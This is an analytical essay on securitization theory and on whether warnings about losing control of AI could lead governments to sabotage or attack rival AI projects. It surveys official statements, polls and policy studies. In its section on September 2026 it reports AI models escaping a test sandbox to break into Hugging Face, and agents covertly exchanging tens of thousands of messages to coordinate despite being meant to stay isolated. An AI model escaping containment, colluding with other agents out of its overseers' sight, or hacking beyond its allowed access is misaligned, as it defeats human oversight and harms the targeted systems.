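# Treating loss of control over AI as a security threat, and its effect on doctrines of preventive attack

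## Securitization, loss of control and preventive attack

Securitization is the process by which people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival that justifies measures outside normal politics. The term comes from international relations, where scholars have used it to study migration, terrorism, epidemics and climate change. It is now relevant to artificial intelligence because a growing number of officials and researchers warn that advanced AI could escape human control and endanger humanity.

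Such a warning may be correct, and ignoring a correct warning could be disastrous. It may also give a government a reason to sabotage or bomb a rival's AI project before the project produces the system the government fears. The likelihood of such an attack depends on the steps between the warning and the attack. Explaining those steps requires some terms from security studies and from AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm.

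### How an issue becomes a matter of security

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde's *Security* (1998) gave the theory its standard form. Their approach is called the Copenhagen School because the three worked together at a peace research institute in Copenhagen. Baele and Thomson recount in their textbook chapter *Securitization Theory* that security scholars were then arguing over whether to study only military force or also poverty, migration and failing states. Wæver had already complained in *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995) that the wider agenda had no stopping point, since "security" would come to mean everything politically desirable. The Copenhagen scholars asked how people come to treat an issue as a security issue, rather than which issues really are security issues.

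On their account, securitization starts with a speaker, the securitizing actor. This is usually someone with authority, such as a minister, but it can also be a lobby or pressure group. The speaker declares that some danger threatens the survival of a referent object, which is something with a claim to survive. The referent object is most often a state, but it could be an economy, a religious community, an ecosystem or (in what theorists call macrosecuritization) humanity as a whole. The speaker also demands extraordinary measures that normal political rules would forbid or block, such as secrecy, emergency powers or force. The people whose acceptance the speaker needs are the audience.

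The speaker's part on its own is only a securitizing move. Securitization happens if the audience accepts both the danger and the measures, and many audiences don't. *'Securitization' revisited* (Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, 2016), a review of the field, points out that researchers have mostly studied moves that succeeded. Anyone who reads only those studies will overestimate how reliably alarming speeches lead to emergency measures.

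Traffic accidents kill far more people each year than terrorist attacks do, according to Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), an explainer on securitization theory. Governments handle traffic accidents with speed limits and seat-belt laws, but since September 2001 they have answered terrorism with mass surveillance, suspended civil rights and wars. One difference is that terrorists mean to kill and drivers mostly don't. The theory can account for this, since Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde thought that features of the danger itself could help or hinder a securitizing move, and an enemy presumably helps. An AI system that slips out of its developers' hands appears to have no enemy behind it, so it matters a good deal whether somebody attributes the danger to one.

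A securitized danger may still be real. The theory borrows from the philosopher John L. Austin, who noticed that some utterances perform an action instead of describing a fact. Saying "I do" at a wedding, for example, isn't true or false, but it can fail to take effect. Stritzel (2007), in *Towards a Theory of Securitization*, explains that applying Austin to security moves the question from whether a threat claim is true to what happens because someone made it. A false claim can have serious consequences. Balzacq and his co-authors open with George W. Bush, who persuaded most Americans that Saddam Hussein had a stock of usable weapons of mass destruction. There was no such stock, but the invasion of Iraq went ahead. A true claim could also lead to action, or have no effect. So showing that a warning about AI works as a securitizing move doesn't establish whether the warning is right. Even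 someone who proves the danger real must still show that emergency measures are a sensible response.

Most Copenhagen scholars think securitization is usually bad, because it closes down debate and hands power to whoever declares the emergency. They prefer desecuritization, moving an issue from emergency treatment back into normal politics. Some critics answer that certain dangers deserve emergency treatment, and their usual example is the climate crisis. Many people who warn about AI take much the same position.

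### Whether the words do the work

The main dispute within the theory is over what gives a threat claim its power. In Wæver's early version, the power comes from the utterance. A representative of the state who says "security" claims a special right to use whatever means are necessary, and an issue is "a security problem when the elites declare it to be so." By 1998 he and his co-authors were writing that an issue becomes securitized "only if and when the audience accepts it as such." Stritzel found both views on a single page of the 1998 book and argues that they belong to separate theories, one about the power of words and one about a social process in which speakers, listeners and circumstances all count.

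He sides with the second, and so does Thierry Balzacq, who holds that context has an independent effect and can determine both how a claim sounds and who is in a position to make it. Stritzel breaks the process into the text of the claim, the existing stock of ideas it draws on, and the positional power of the people making it. His example is organized crime in the United States. From the early 1950s to the late 1960s, officials came to present it as a threat to the whole country, drawing on memories of Prohibition, gangster films, and an old suspicion of big cities as places of vice. The main securitizing actor, the Federal Bureau of Narcotics, worked largely in the background for much of that time, using its control over information, so a study of famous speeches alone would have missed its role. Warnings about AI can draw on a comparable stock of images, going back at least to the machines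 in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872).

Bringing in the audience also creates problems, because nobody has settled what acceptance consists of. The founders asked only that a claim gain enough resonance to provide a platform for emergency measures, and resonance is hard to measure. One later proposal treats a change of policy as the sign of acceptance, but policies change by degrees. It is also unclear which audience has to accept the claim. Mark Salter distinguishes popular, elite, technocratic and scientific settings, each with its own expectations. Balzacq and colleagues suggest looking for the "enabling audience," whose agreement empowers somebody to act, and cite Paul Roe's work on the British decision to invade Iraq in 2003. Tony Blair failed to win the moral support of the public, but the formal agreement of Parliament was enough for him to go ahead.

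Stritzel asks what happens to the securitization model when the speaker is a dictator. The question is relevant to AI because one of the two leading AI powers is not a democracy. Even in a democracy, the enabling audience for a covert operation might be just a president and a few advisers. Public beliefs about AI might then do little to encourage or restrain an attack.

Other researchers study routines rather than dramatic moments. They look at shared police databases, for example, or the waiting zones that governments set up inside airports, and find that officials often create seemingly exceptional arrangements through ordinary laws. If these researchers are right, an issue can be securitized without a declared emergency.

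Few scholars now defend the pure speech-act view, and the Iraq case alone makes it hard to defend, because the same government made the same claim to two audiences and got two different answers. If a warning's effect depended only on its wording, people who warn about AI could avoid dangerous side effects by choosing better words. But if the effect also depends heavily on context, even a careful warning could end badly in a year of high tension between governments, while a lurid one might do nothing in a calm year.

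### Threat framing and risk framing

Wording still matters somewhat, and the scholar Olaf Corry developed an especially useful distinction between threat framing and risk framing. Threat framing describes a danger as direct, urgent and existential, and as calling for defense. An example is "Their laboratory is about to build something that will kill us," which identifies somebody to stop. Risk framing describes a danger as a set of conditions that could lead to harm and that people can govern by precaution. Someone using it could say of the same laboratory, "Laboratories that train powerful systems without outside testing make a serious accident more likely," which identifies a practice to change.

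Wæver gives a reason to expect the first kind to tend toward conflict. He argues that talking about any problem as security still evokes an image of threat and defense and gives the state a leading role. He traces this image to war, which Clausewitz describes as a test of will in which neither side can safely hold back, so each drives the other toward extremes. Wæver thinks the same structure can carry over into areas where there is no armed conflict. His argument rests on the history of the concept and does not establish how often real governments behave this way. Other scholars, Stritzel reports, point out that much security work takes place well below the level of emergency.

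### Loss of control, misalignment and misuse

People use "loss of control" for events of very different sizes. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis that more than 100 experts helped prepare, classes it as a malfunction. The report's other two categories are malicious use and systemic risks, such as effects on jobs. It defines loss of control as one or more AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible." *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts this definition for planning emergency responses.

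Other definitions are much broader. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI testing organization Apollo Research, compared several. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, people have lost control of a model if they can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut it down. Stix and her colleagues mention a coding system that wiped a company's production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. That would arguably count as loss of control under the European code, but not under the 2025 edition of the international report, which required that there be no clear path to regaining control.

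Their own solution is to grade events by how much harm they do and how hard they are to stop. "Deviation" covers harm that people can contain fairly easily. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage but can still be contained, and "strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, with human extinction as the main example. They put the line between the first two grades at roughly $1.4 billion in economic losses, adapting a threshold the US government has used for national-level cyberattacks. They reviewed 130 works to fill in the scale and found 40 scenarios, only 12 of them concrete enough to quantify. Four of those 12 ended in extinction, though the authors concede that extinction is unusually easy to quantify, which may inflate its share.

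A securitizing move has to present a threat to survival, so it relies on cases at the top of this scale. The incidents that Stix and her colleagues cite as having already happened are near the bottom. Because "loss of control" covers both, a speaker can move from one to the other without changing terms. Stix and her colleagues also worry about this, and write that a loose definition invites cries of "wolf" and then disbelief.

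The term also translates poorly. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, reports that Chinese writing has no established definition of loss of control for AI. It says the Chinese word can mean either that a thing fails to work according to set rules or human wishes, or that people lose their ability to operate and manage it. American and Chinese officials who both say they fear loss of control may therefore have different events in mind.

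Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) use a still broader definition in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and conclude that people can lose it through disruption alone, without any AI system gaining control of anything. This is attractive as an account of what people care about, but arguments about war rely mostly on the narrower sense, in which AI systems act outside human control and people cannot readily regain it.

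Misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend, can cause loss of control, but either can occur without the other. If developers can still switch off a misaligned system, they have not lost control of it. Stix and her colleagues argue that "pure malfunctions," faults that involve no misalignment, could also lead to loss of control, so even a complete solution to misalignment would leave some danger.

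Misuse means that a person directs an AI system to do harm, and the system may be working perfectly. The same is true when a rival government deliberately uses AI to win a war or dominate its neighbors. In both cases the people in charge of the system are getting what they want from it and could presumably stop. After a loss of control they could not, and they would probably be among the first victims. A rival government is therefore an adversary if the danger is deliberate use, but if the danger is loss of control, it is carelessly endangering itself along with everyone else. Speakers who say only that a rival's AI is "dangerous" leave it unclear which danger they mean, and the two call for different responses. Threats may deter a government from using a weapon, and might deter it from risking an accident, but they can't deter the accident itself.

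### Preventive attack, preemptive attack and sabotage

A preemptive attack aims to forestall an assault that the attacker believes is imminent. The usual example is Israel's strike on Egyptian airfields in June 1967, when Egyptian troops were massed in the Sinai, although historians still argue over how close Egypt was to attacking. A preventive attack aims to stop a danger that may arise later. Israel's 1981 bombing of an unfinished Iraqi reactor was preventive. By this definition, the 2003 invasion of Iraq was too, although the Bush administration preferred the word "preemption." Governments have good reason to prefer that word, because the law on the use of force leaves much less room for prevention.

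Bombing a data center because a system in training there might one day escape would be a preventive attack. It might be preemptive if the attacker knew the escape was hours away. But preemption depends on signs of an adversary's intention, such as troops moving up or missiles being fueled, and nobody intends a loss of control. Without such signs, the most worried adviser's judgment is likely to determine what counts as "imminent".

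The argument for acting early is old. Wæver quotes Hobbes, who argued that a sovereign charged with keeping the peace has a right to the means of keeping it, including whatever must be done "before hand." An audience that has accepted that survival is threatened has already accepted most of this argument.

Attacks also differ in method. Sabotage damages or disrupts a project by covert or deniable means, such as malicious software or a recruited insider. Open force, such as a missile strike, involves no serious attempt at concealment. Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked uranium centrifuges in Iran, was preventive sabotage. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. Sabotage usually kills fewer people than open force, and a smaller audience has to accept it, because a leader can order it without a vote or a speech. That makes it easier to start, but whether the conflict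 stays small depends on how the victim responds.

### From warning to force

The worry that warnings about AI could help to bring on a war rests on a chain of five steps:

1. Somebody warns that loss of control over AI threatens survival and calls for extraordinary measures.
2. An audience with the power to authorize such measures accepts the warning.
3. That audience settles on a referent object, either humanity or its own nation.
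4. It places the blame on a rival, whose project becomes the thing to stop.
5. It turns to force, whether by sabotage or by open attack.

Any of these steps can fail. Audiences may dismiss the threat, or they may see humanity as what needs protecting and seek an agreement with the rival. They may blame their own country's companies. Even if they blame the rival, they may decide that an attack would be too dangerous.

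The order of the steps isn't fixed either. A government that already regards another as its enemy may begin at the fourth step and adopt the warning later, as a respectable reason for what it already wanted to do. In that case, the warning adds much less to the danger of war than the chain suggests, and softening it would not reduce that danger much.

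## Official and expert warnings, and how far they have been accepted

A warning can lead to military force only if people with the power to order it accept the warning, or at least find it useful. Warnings about loss of control are now common, and some of the bluntest come from people who build AI systems, but they have been accepted unevenly. President Donald Trump, who would presumably have to approve any American attack on a foreign AI project, called the recent concerns a hoax in September 2026.

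### The statements of 2023 and 2024

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement signed by hundreds of AI researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The signatories named no rival and proposed no specific measures.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, issued statements from Oxford in 2023 and from Beijing and Venice in 2024. The scientists called for more safety research and an international system of governance to protect humanity, and they blamed no particular country.

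Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, classify the Dialogues' statements as risk framing but the 2023 sentence as threat framing, because its signatories spoke of extinction, sounded urgent and listed AI alongside nuclear war. Their reading of the 2023 sentence seems too strong. Threat framing calls for defense, but the signatories named no adversary and proposed no emergency measure. It would be more accurate to call the sentence half of a securitizing move, because it makes the claim about survival but leaves those who accept it to propose the measures.

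Governments soon took up some of this language. At a summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, declared that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm," and mentioned unintended problems of control as one possible cause. They agreed only to cooperate on research and keep meeting.

### Official language since 2025

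The tone in Washington changed when Trump returned to office. Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the industry (Adamson and Madhani, *JD Vance says AI is ‘on par with the invention of the steam engine’*, 2025). Neither the United States nor Britain signed the summit's declaration. Britain objected partly because it thought the declaration dealt too lightly with national security.

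Later that month the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The minister responsible talked mainly about weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse, which are all forms of misuse by people whom the police or the armed forces can pursue. The institute continued its technical work on loss of control, but ministers no longer emphasised that danger.

The European Union has done more than most to write loss of control into its rules. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists it as one of four risks that makers of the most capable models should assess. The others are help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Companies sign the code voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and it mostly requires risk assessment and paperwork.

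Chinese official documents contain some of the plainest descriptions of the danger. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping announced in October 2023, demands that AI always remain under human control. In its AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2024, a government standards committee listed the possibility that AI systems will acquire outside resources, copy themselves, seek power and try to seize control from people. The committee's 2025 revision made preventing loss of control a guiding principle.

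These documents don't name any rival as the source of that danger. The remedies they propose are testing, standards and traceability, so the framing is almost purely one of risk. The 2024 framework does criticize other countries, but over export restrictions. It isn't binding, so it doesn't commit anyone to very much.

### The warnings of September 2026

Expert warnings became much louder in September 2026, after a summer of incidents. During a test of hacking skills, OpenAI's models escaped the environment built to isolate them, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* (Franzen, 2026) describes a finding by METR, an independent evaluator, that about 1,200 AI agents discovered a way to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About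 700 of the agents joined the attack.

Anthropic and Meta disclosed break-ins by their own models within weeks, though some observers pointed out that people had switched off some of the guardrails in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, as ABC News reported in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal. On Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues' scale, this was a "deviation," the mildest grade of loss of control. But it had happened outside the laboratory, and the people who then raised the alarm could cite it.

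Jacob Coxon was the first to reach a mass audience with such a warning. He had worked on training methods at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and he resigned with a long post on X. He wrote that the companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." He blamed staff at both companies, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. He thought OpenAI staff had not absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic staff understood it well but had locked themselves into a race because they trusted no competitor to be as careful.

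The post drew more than 150 million views within days. Forlini (2026) complained in *Fortune* that Coxon had failed to say what anybody should do about the danger. Coxon had urged other researchers to speak up or consider leaving, which gave readers outside the laboratories little to act on. He was more specific on Fox News. In remarks quoted by The Daily Wire, he called for international cooperation, arguing that an AI arms race would be uniquely disastrous. The most widely read warning of the year named no foreign rival, and Coxon argued against treating the problem as a contest with one.

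Securitization theorists would ask what standing Coxon had to be believed. Critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing," or advertising its products by calling them terrifying, as Bloomberg Government noted in *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). But Coxon told Axios (*Scoop*, September 2026) that he had quit two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain by raising the company's value.

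Two current Anthropic employees backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at "greater than 10 percent" and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that senior staff worry more than junior staff. He said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. In July, more than 1,300 employees of several leading laboratories had already signed a letter asking for tools to slow automated AI development.

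Hubinger's number is close to older expert estimates. Nolan cites a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe. The typical answer rose to 10 percent when researchers were asked about such an outcome resulting from people losing control of advanced AI. A narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one that includes it, so these researchers probably had no settled estimate. Hubinger's statement in 2026 was new because a named safety lead was speaking publicly about a technology his own employer was building.

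Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), added his own warning on September 12 in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He was alarmed that AI had begun to speed up the development of AI, which could outpace people's ability to understand and control it. He was also alarmed by the attack on Hugging Face, and worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would be a far bigger event than the Hugging Face attack but, as he described it, well short of extinction.

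Amodei proposed three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees, and Anthropic immediately committed to this. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He stressed that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress." Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed with him within hours and promised to bring in evaluators too.

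None of this requires emergency powers, and Amodei has been wary of them before. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he criticized people who in 2023 and 2024 had called for "extreme actions without having the evidence that would justify them." In June he wrote that governments have grave powers and that it is usually best not to use them too hastily.

But Amodei did name China as a rival. In his September essay, he asked Washington to stop selling powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to crack down on smuggling (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026). In January he had also said that powerful AI might be "the single most serious national security threat" in a century (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). By December he said he would support a pause only if it was verifiable and included China (Betz, *Anthropic CEO backs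 AI pause on one condition*, 2026).

Amodei blames the danger of losing control of AI on companies that build too fast, including his own, and treats China mainly as the reason America can't simply stop. A hurried listener could easily confuse the two points. In *The Race to What?*, Stefan Bauschard (2026) sees a contradiction in Amodei's essay. Bauschard writes that Amodei thinks a Chinese lead in AI would be gravely dangerous, but asks why, if AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances, we should assume the United States would still control its own. The question seems fair, but it doesn't refute Amodei, because someone can consistently fear both outcomes and want a modest lead as insurance against one of them.

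### How governments answered

In the days after Coxon's resignation, Trump rejected the idea that AI could threaten humanity and said his priority was to keep the United States ahead of China, according to Business Standard's *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction* (2026). He was angrier after Amodei's essay, describing efforts to limit the technology as part of a "SICK conspiracy," Global News reported in *Trump calls recent concerns about AI risks a “hoax”* (2026). By then AI danger was becoming an issue in the midterm elections, as Edelson observed in *Battle over AI escalates and Trump attacks those demanding restrictions* (2026).

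Vance gave the fuller argument. Sunil's *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development* (2026) reports that he first called AI companies' requests for regulation a "Trojan horse." Two weeks later, after a White House meeting with technology executives, he addressed the fear of extinction. He said many Americans hear "AI" and think of Skynet, the computer network that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films, "and that's just not gonna happen" (IANS, *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance*, 2026). He did worry about careless product design and, above all, hacking, for which he recommended better cyber defense. Otherwise he preferred to rely on competition and existing product liability law, with new rules only if those failed.

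This is close to a textbook refusal of a securitizing move. Vance denied that survival was at stake and left the rest of the problem to ordinary law. Familiar film images also gave him an easy way to make the warning sound childish, whereas gangster films had strengthened the warnings about organized crime that Stritzel studied.

Vance's reply did not engage with the evidence. Amodei and Marks had pointed to systems that broke out of secure test environments and attacked real companies unprompted. Vance acknowledged that some models are remarkably good at hacking, but he spoke of hackers using them and did not address the possibility that a model might hack on its own initiative. Researchers, meanwhile, increasingly found it plausible that AI could break away to pursue its own agenda, according to an Associated Press report that SecurityWeek ran as *Worries About an AI Internet Takeover Gain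 New Urgency Among Doomsday Scenarios* (2026).

Some members of Congress disagreed with the White House and called for limits that same week, according to Constantin in *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (2026). The European Union also called for limits and wanted global rules. The American and Chinese governments planned a dialogue on AI for that month, and the Center for American Progress, in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), urged them to use it to define urgent safety concerns and share research.

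China's commerce ministry condemned Amodei's essay, and Stan's headline sums up the official view as "a Cold War script." Commerce officials could read the essay as a trade measure with a safety argument attached, since its requests about chips would hurt Chinese companies immediately, while global coordination was a distant third step. Chinese standards writers had accepted the danger two years earlier, but Chinese officials rejected an American's version of it in which their country was partly the problem.

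In November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres renewed his call for international governance of AI. The UN routinely asks governments to negotiate, so his call can't count as an extraordinary measure.

### Two attempts to measure official language

Widely reported speeches may be a poor guide to what governments write when few people are paying attention, so two groups of researchers have counted words in larger sets of documents.

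Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells gathered 25 American "speech acts" from government bodies, scientific and technical organizations, CNN and *The New York Times*. They labeled passages with 30 codes, such as "risk," "adversary" and "regulation." They took their first codes from securitization theory and added others as they read. They counted how often each code appeared and which ones appeared together. "Security" appeared 1,367 times, "risk" 1,135, "threat" 383 and "adversary" 255.

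Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells mainly compare two official documents. In a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president, "militarization" made up 10.67 percent of all codings and "regulation" 3.34 percent. In President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, "militarization" made up 1.60 percent and "regulation" 20.32 percent. The commission's report also referred to China 696 times. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that American officials talk about AI in two ways, one based on threats and the other on risks, and that an institution's mandate has a lot to do with which one its staff use.

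That conclusion is plausible, but the numbers support it less well than they seem to. The code for "militarization" seems to pick up a document's topic as much as its framing. Congress set up the commission to study AI and national security, so its members were bound to write about armed forces whatever they thought of the danger. In a 2020 report on the same subject by the Congressional Research Service, whose job is to brief legislators neutrally, the code reached 43.7 percent. That is about four times the commission's figure, but it is unlikely to mean that the service was four times as alarmed.

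The commission's document is its interim report of November 2019, four years before Biden's order, and ChatGPT was released in between. The difference could therefore reflect the period, the institution or the party in power. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells raise the last possibility but call their evidence for it inconclusive. They don't report checking whether a second reader would have coded the passages the same way. Their documents are all American and stop in 2024, so the study doesn't cover Trump's second term.

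Their table of codes that occur together is less prominent but matters more for the link between loss of control and force. In it, "control" coincides with "catastrophic" 41 times and with "adversary" 13 times, while "militarization" coincides with "adversary" 18 times and never with "catastrophic". So up to 2024, Americans mostly wrote about catastrophe and military rivalry in separate passages. Some experts were exceptions, notably Leopold Aschenbrenner in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. The evidence is rough, since "control" could also cover export controls or arms control. Still, if official thinking had already combined fear of catastrophe with fear of China, one would expect "militarization" and "catastrophic" to coincide at least sometimes.

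Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, cover more countries. They took official policy texts from the United States, the European Union and China from 2023 to 2025 and built a network for each, linking two terms if they tend to appear within 15 words of each other. They measured this tendency with normalized pointwise mutual information, which is 0 if two terms appear together as often as chance would predict and 1 if they appear only together. They then identified which terms had the most links, which were linked to other well-linked terms, and which were closest to "safety." They interpreted the terms with the most links as what a government thinks the problem is, and the terms with well-linked neighbors as the means it uses to act.

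| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms with the most links | high risk, AI system, rights | risk, AI, rights | safety/security, AI, model |
| Terms linked to other well-linked terms | conformity assessment, notified body, quality management | education, employment, finance | generated content, labeling, content |
| Terms closest to "safety" | health, security, trustworthy AI | robustness, reliability, risk mitigation | stability, testing, rights and interests |

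In Guo and Zhang's interpretation, the three governments use the same words for different things. Europeans treat AI as a product to certify, Americans as a system to optimize, and the Chinese as part of the social order. In Chinese, the single word *anquan* means both safety and security. They think international coordination fails because the governments have different things in mind, not because they disagree about values.

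That interpretation may go too far. The result depends heavily on which documents were in each group, because laws about product certification naturally mention certification often, and Chinese rules on labeling AI-generated content naturally mention labels often. The method also kept links for a few terms, including "AI" and "safety," based on raw counts even when the statistical association was weak. The American texts included Biden's order, which Trump revoked in January 2025.

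Guo and Zhang assume that all three governments have already securitized AI, and ask why the results differ so much. Their own findings make that assumption doubtful. They list the five leading terms on each of three measures for each government, and none of the 45 entries is "control," "catastrophe" or "extinction." The lists instead contain terms such as auditors, technical documentation, filing requirements and service providers. A term can matter without reaching the top five, but these are the words of officials regulating an industry, and few if any suggest an emergency.

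### Polls, laws and extraordinary measures

Public opinion has gone further than policy in accepting the warnings. In an Associated Press-NORC poll from early October 2026, 64 percent of American adults said AI was developing too fast, 27 percent said the pace was about right and 8 percent said it was too slow. The blogger josefely (2026), who quotes the poll in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, adds that majorities in every party, age group and gender chose "too fast".

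The 64 percent doesn't measure belief in loss of control, because people can also want AI to slow down over electricity bills, lost jobs, inequality or cyberattacks. josefely, who favors a slowdown, reports that many friends support one for such everyday reasons without knowing the AI safety arguments. The poll therefore shows that the public would probably tolerate stricter rules, but not that it has accepted AI as a threat to its survival, as securitization would require. It is even weaker evidence of whether people would accept secrecy, emergency powers or an attack in response.

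Laws are a better test of what officials have accepted, and a few mention loss of control. California's SB 53, which the legislature passed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. These incidents include loss of control of a frontier model (one of the most capable kind) that causes death or injury. California's legislators took the danger seriously enough to define it in law, but they handled it the way governments handle industrial accidents.

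Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* argues that Amodei's remedy will arrive too late if the danger is as near as he says. He favors starting with transparency laws and adding binding rules once the evidence is in. But by his own estimate in January, powerful AI was only one or two years away, and it took almost three years from the release of ChatGPT to pass even a light law in one state. Amodei has argued that hasty laws often turn into safety theater. Whether or not that answers the criticism, the mismatch helps show how far securitization has gone, since even the best-placed speaker describes something close to an emergency and then asks for measures that a cautious legislator could support.

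The remaining test is whether any government has taken an extraordinary measure because of loss of control. Biden's order is one candidate, because it used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to require developers to report on the training of their largest models. But Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that drug makers and airlines face similar reporting duties in normal times. They suggest that a better sign of securitization would be a system in which a government registered, monitored and controlled every AI model above some level of ability, but no government has built one.

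Export controls on advanced chips are more intrusive. The United States has imposed them on China since 2022, but it justified them mainly by the military uses of AI, and they predate nearly all of the warnings described above. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project. The program would have been extraordinary, but its purpose was to reach human-level AI sooner, which someone worried mainly about loss of control would be unlikely to want. In both cases officials were worried about a rival's strength.

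Companies have done more than governments. According to Nolan, OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training while they investigated the summer's incidents, though OpenAI began training a much more powerful model in late August. These were voluntary business decisions that broke no political rule. As far as anyone outside government knows, no state has adopted proposals to sabotage other states' AI projects, such as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, but a covert program would not appear in speeches or statutes.

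### Which audiences have accepted the warning

On this evidence, governments mostly handle loss of control through ordinary regulation, if they handle it at all. The view that it is a security threat is only partly accepted, and it has the most support among people with the least power to order an attack.

Many AI researchers, including senior staff at the companies building the technology, have accepted that the danger is existential. Even they tend to ask for a slower pace, outside inspection and international agreement, which are ambitious requests but would mostly be carried out through contracts, statutes and treaties. The American public has accepted, for various reasons, that something is wrong and that AI should slow down. European officials have accepted loss of control as one hazard among several and included it in a compliance system. Chinese officials have acknowledged the danger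 in strongly worded documents, but object to American warnings accompanied by trade restrictions.

Scholars who study security routines would consider this test too strict. They might see incident reports and evaluators inside laboratories as an early form of securitization, and Britain's decision to rename its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute would fit that view. But a definition this loose would also cover aviation safety, and the concept would no longer help explain how a warning leads to war.

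Decisions about force depend most on the small group around an American or Chinese leader. What Chinese leaders say in private about the warnings is unknown. The American president and vice president have publicly rejected the claim that AI threatens human survival, and they did so when the warnings were most prominent and the evidence behind them was newest. Their position could change quickly, particularly after an accident that killed people.

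The White House has, however, already identified a rival, a step that normally comes after accepting the threat. Trump dismissed the danger of extinction and at the same time named China as the competitor that America must beat. If he or a successor came to believe the warning, they would almost certainly worry about China's laboratories first.

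## Humanity or the nation as the thing to be protected

Several scholars think that whether governments restrain themselves or fight depends largely on the referent object, meaning the thing they want to protect. An American president who came to believe that AI could escape human control and kill everyone could see this as a danger to all people, including the Chinese, and seek an agreement with Beijing. With the same belief about the technology, he could instead see it as one more way in which China might destroy the United States, and look for a way to stop China.

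### Why claims made for humanity struggle

Buzan and Wæver (2009), in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations*, introduced macrosecuritization to fill a gap in their theory. The Copenhagen School had mostly studied the middle level of world politics, where states and other organized groups deal with one another, and had argued that most securitization would happen there. Such groups can easily present each other as threats, while people who want to protect individuals or the whole world have trouble finding an audience.

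The trouble is partly practical, because humanity has no parliament or army. Anyone who speaks for it has to convince several governments separately, and each answers to its own public or party. A president who warns of a foreign enemy, by contrast, can address a legislature, an army and taxpayers who already think of themselves as one people.

Claims to protect something larger than a nation do sometimes prevail, and a strong one can organize smaller conflicts. In the Cold War, the standard example, governments fitted local rivalries into the larger conflict for forty years, and the superpowers often kept those rivalries within limits. Some people hope that a shared fear of AI could similarly limit the rivalry between Washington and Beijing. But each side in the Cold War was defending something larger than a state, either the free world or socialism, against the other. A large referent object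 does little for peace if it excludes a powerful enemy, though humanity, at least in principle, includes everyone.

### Sears on why great powers fail

Sears (2020), in *Existential security*, proposed a security policy that treats humankind as the thing to be protected and has states rely on mutual restraint and resilience. In the doctoral dissertation he finished shortly before his death in 2023, he asked why states so seldom behave this way. He called the usual outcome "macrosecuritization failure," in which somebody with a reasonable claim to be heard presents an issue as a threat to humanity's existence and offers hope of survival through extraordinary action, but states don't do enough to reduce the danger.

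Sears examined ten cases, three of them closely: atomic energy in the 1940s, the Biological Weapons Convention and AI since 2014. He found at least partial success in four: the ozone hole, nuclear winter, biological weapons and the spread of nuclear weapons. The other six were international control of atomic energy, global warming, the later campaign to declare a climate emergency, the prohibition of nuclear weapons, biodiversity loss and AI.

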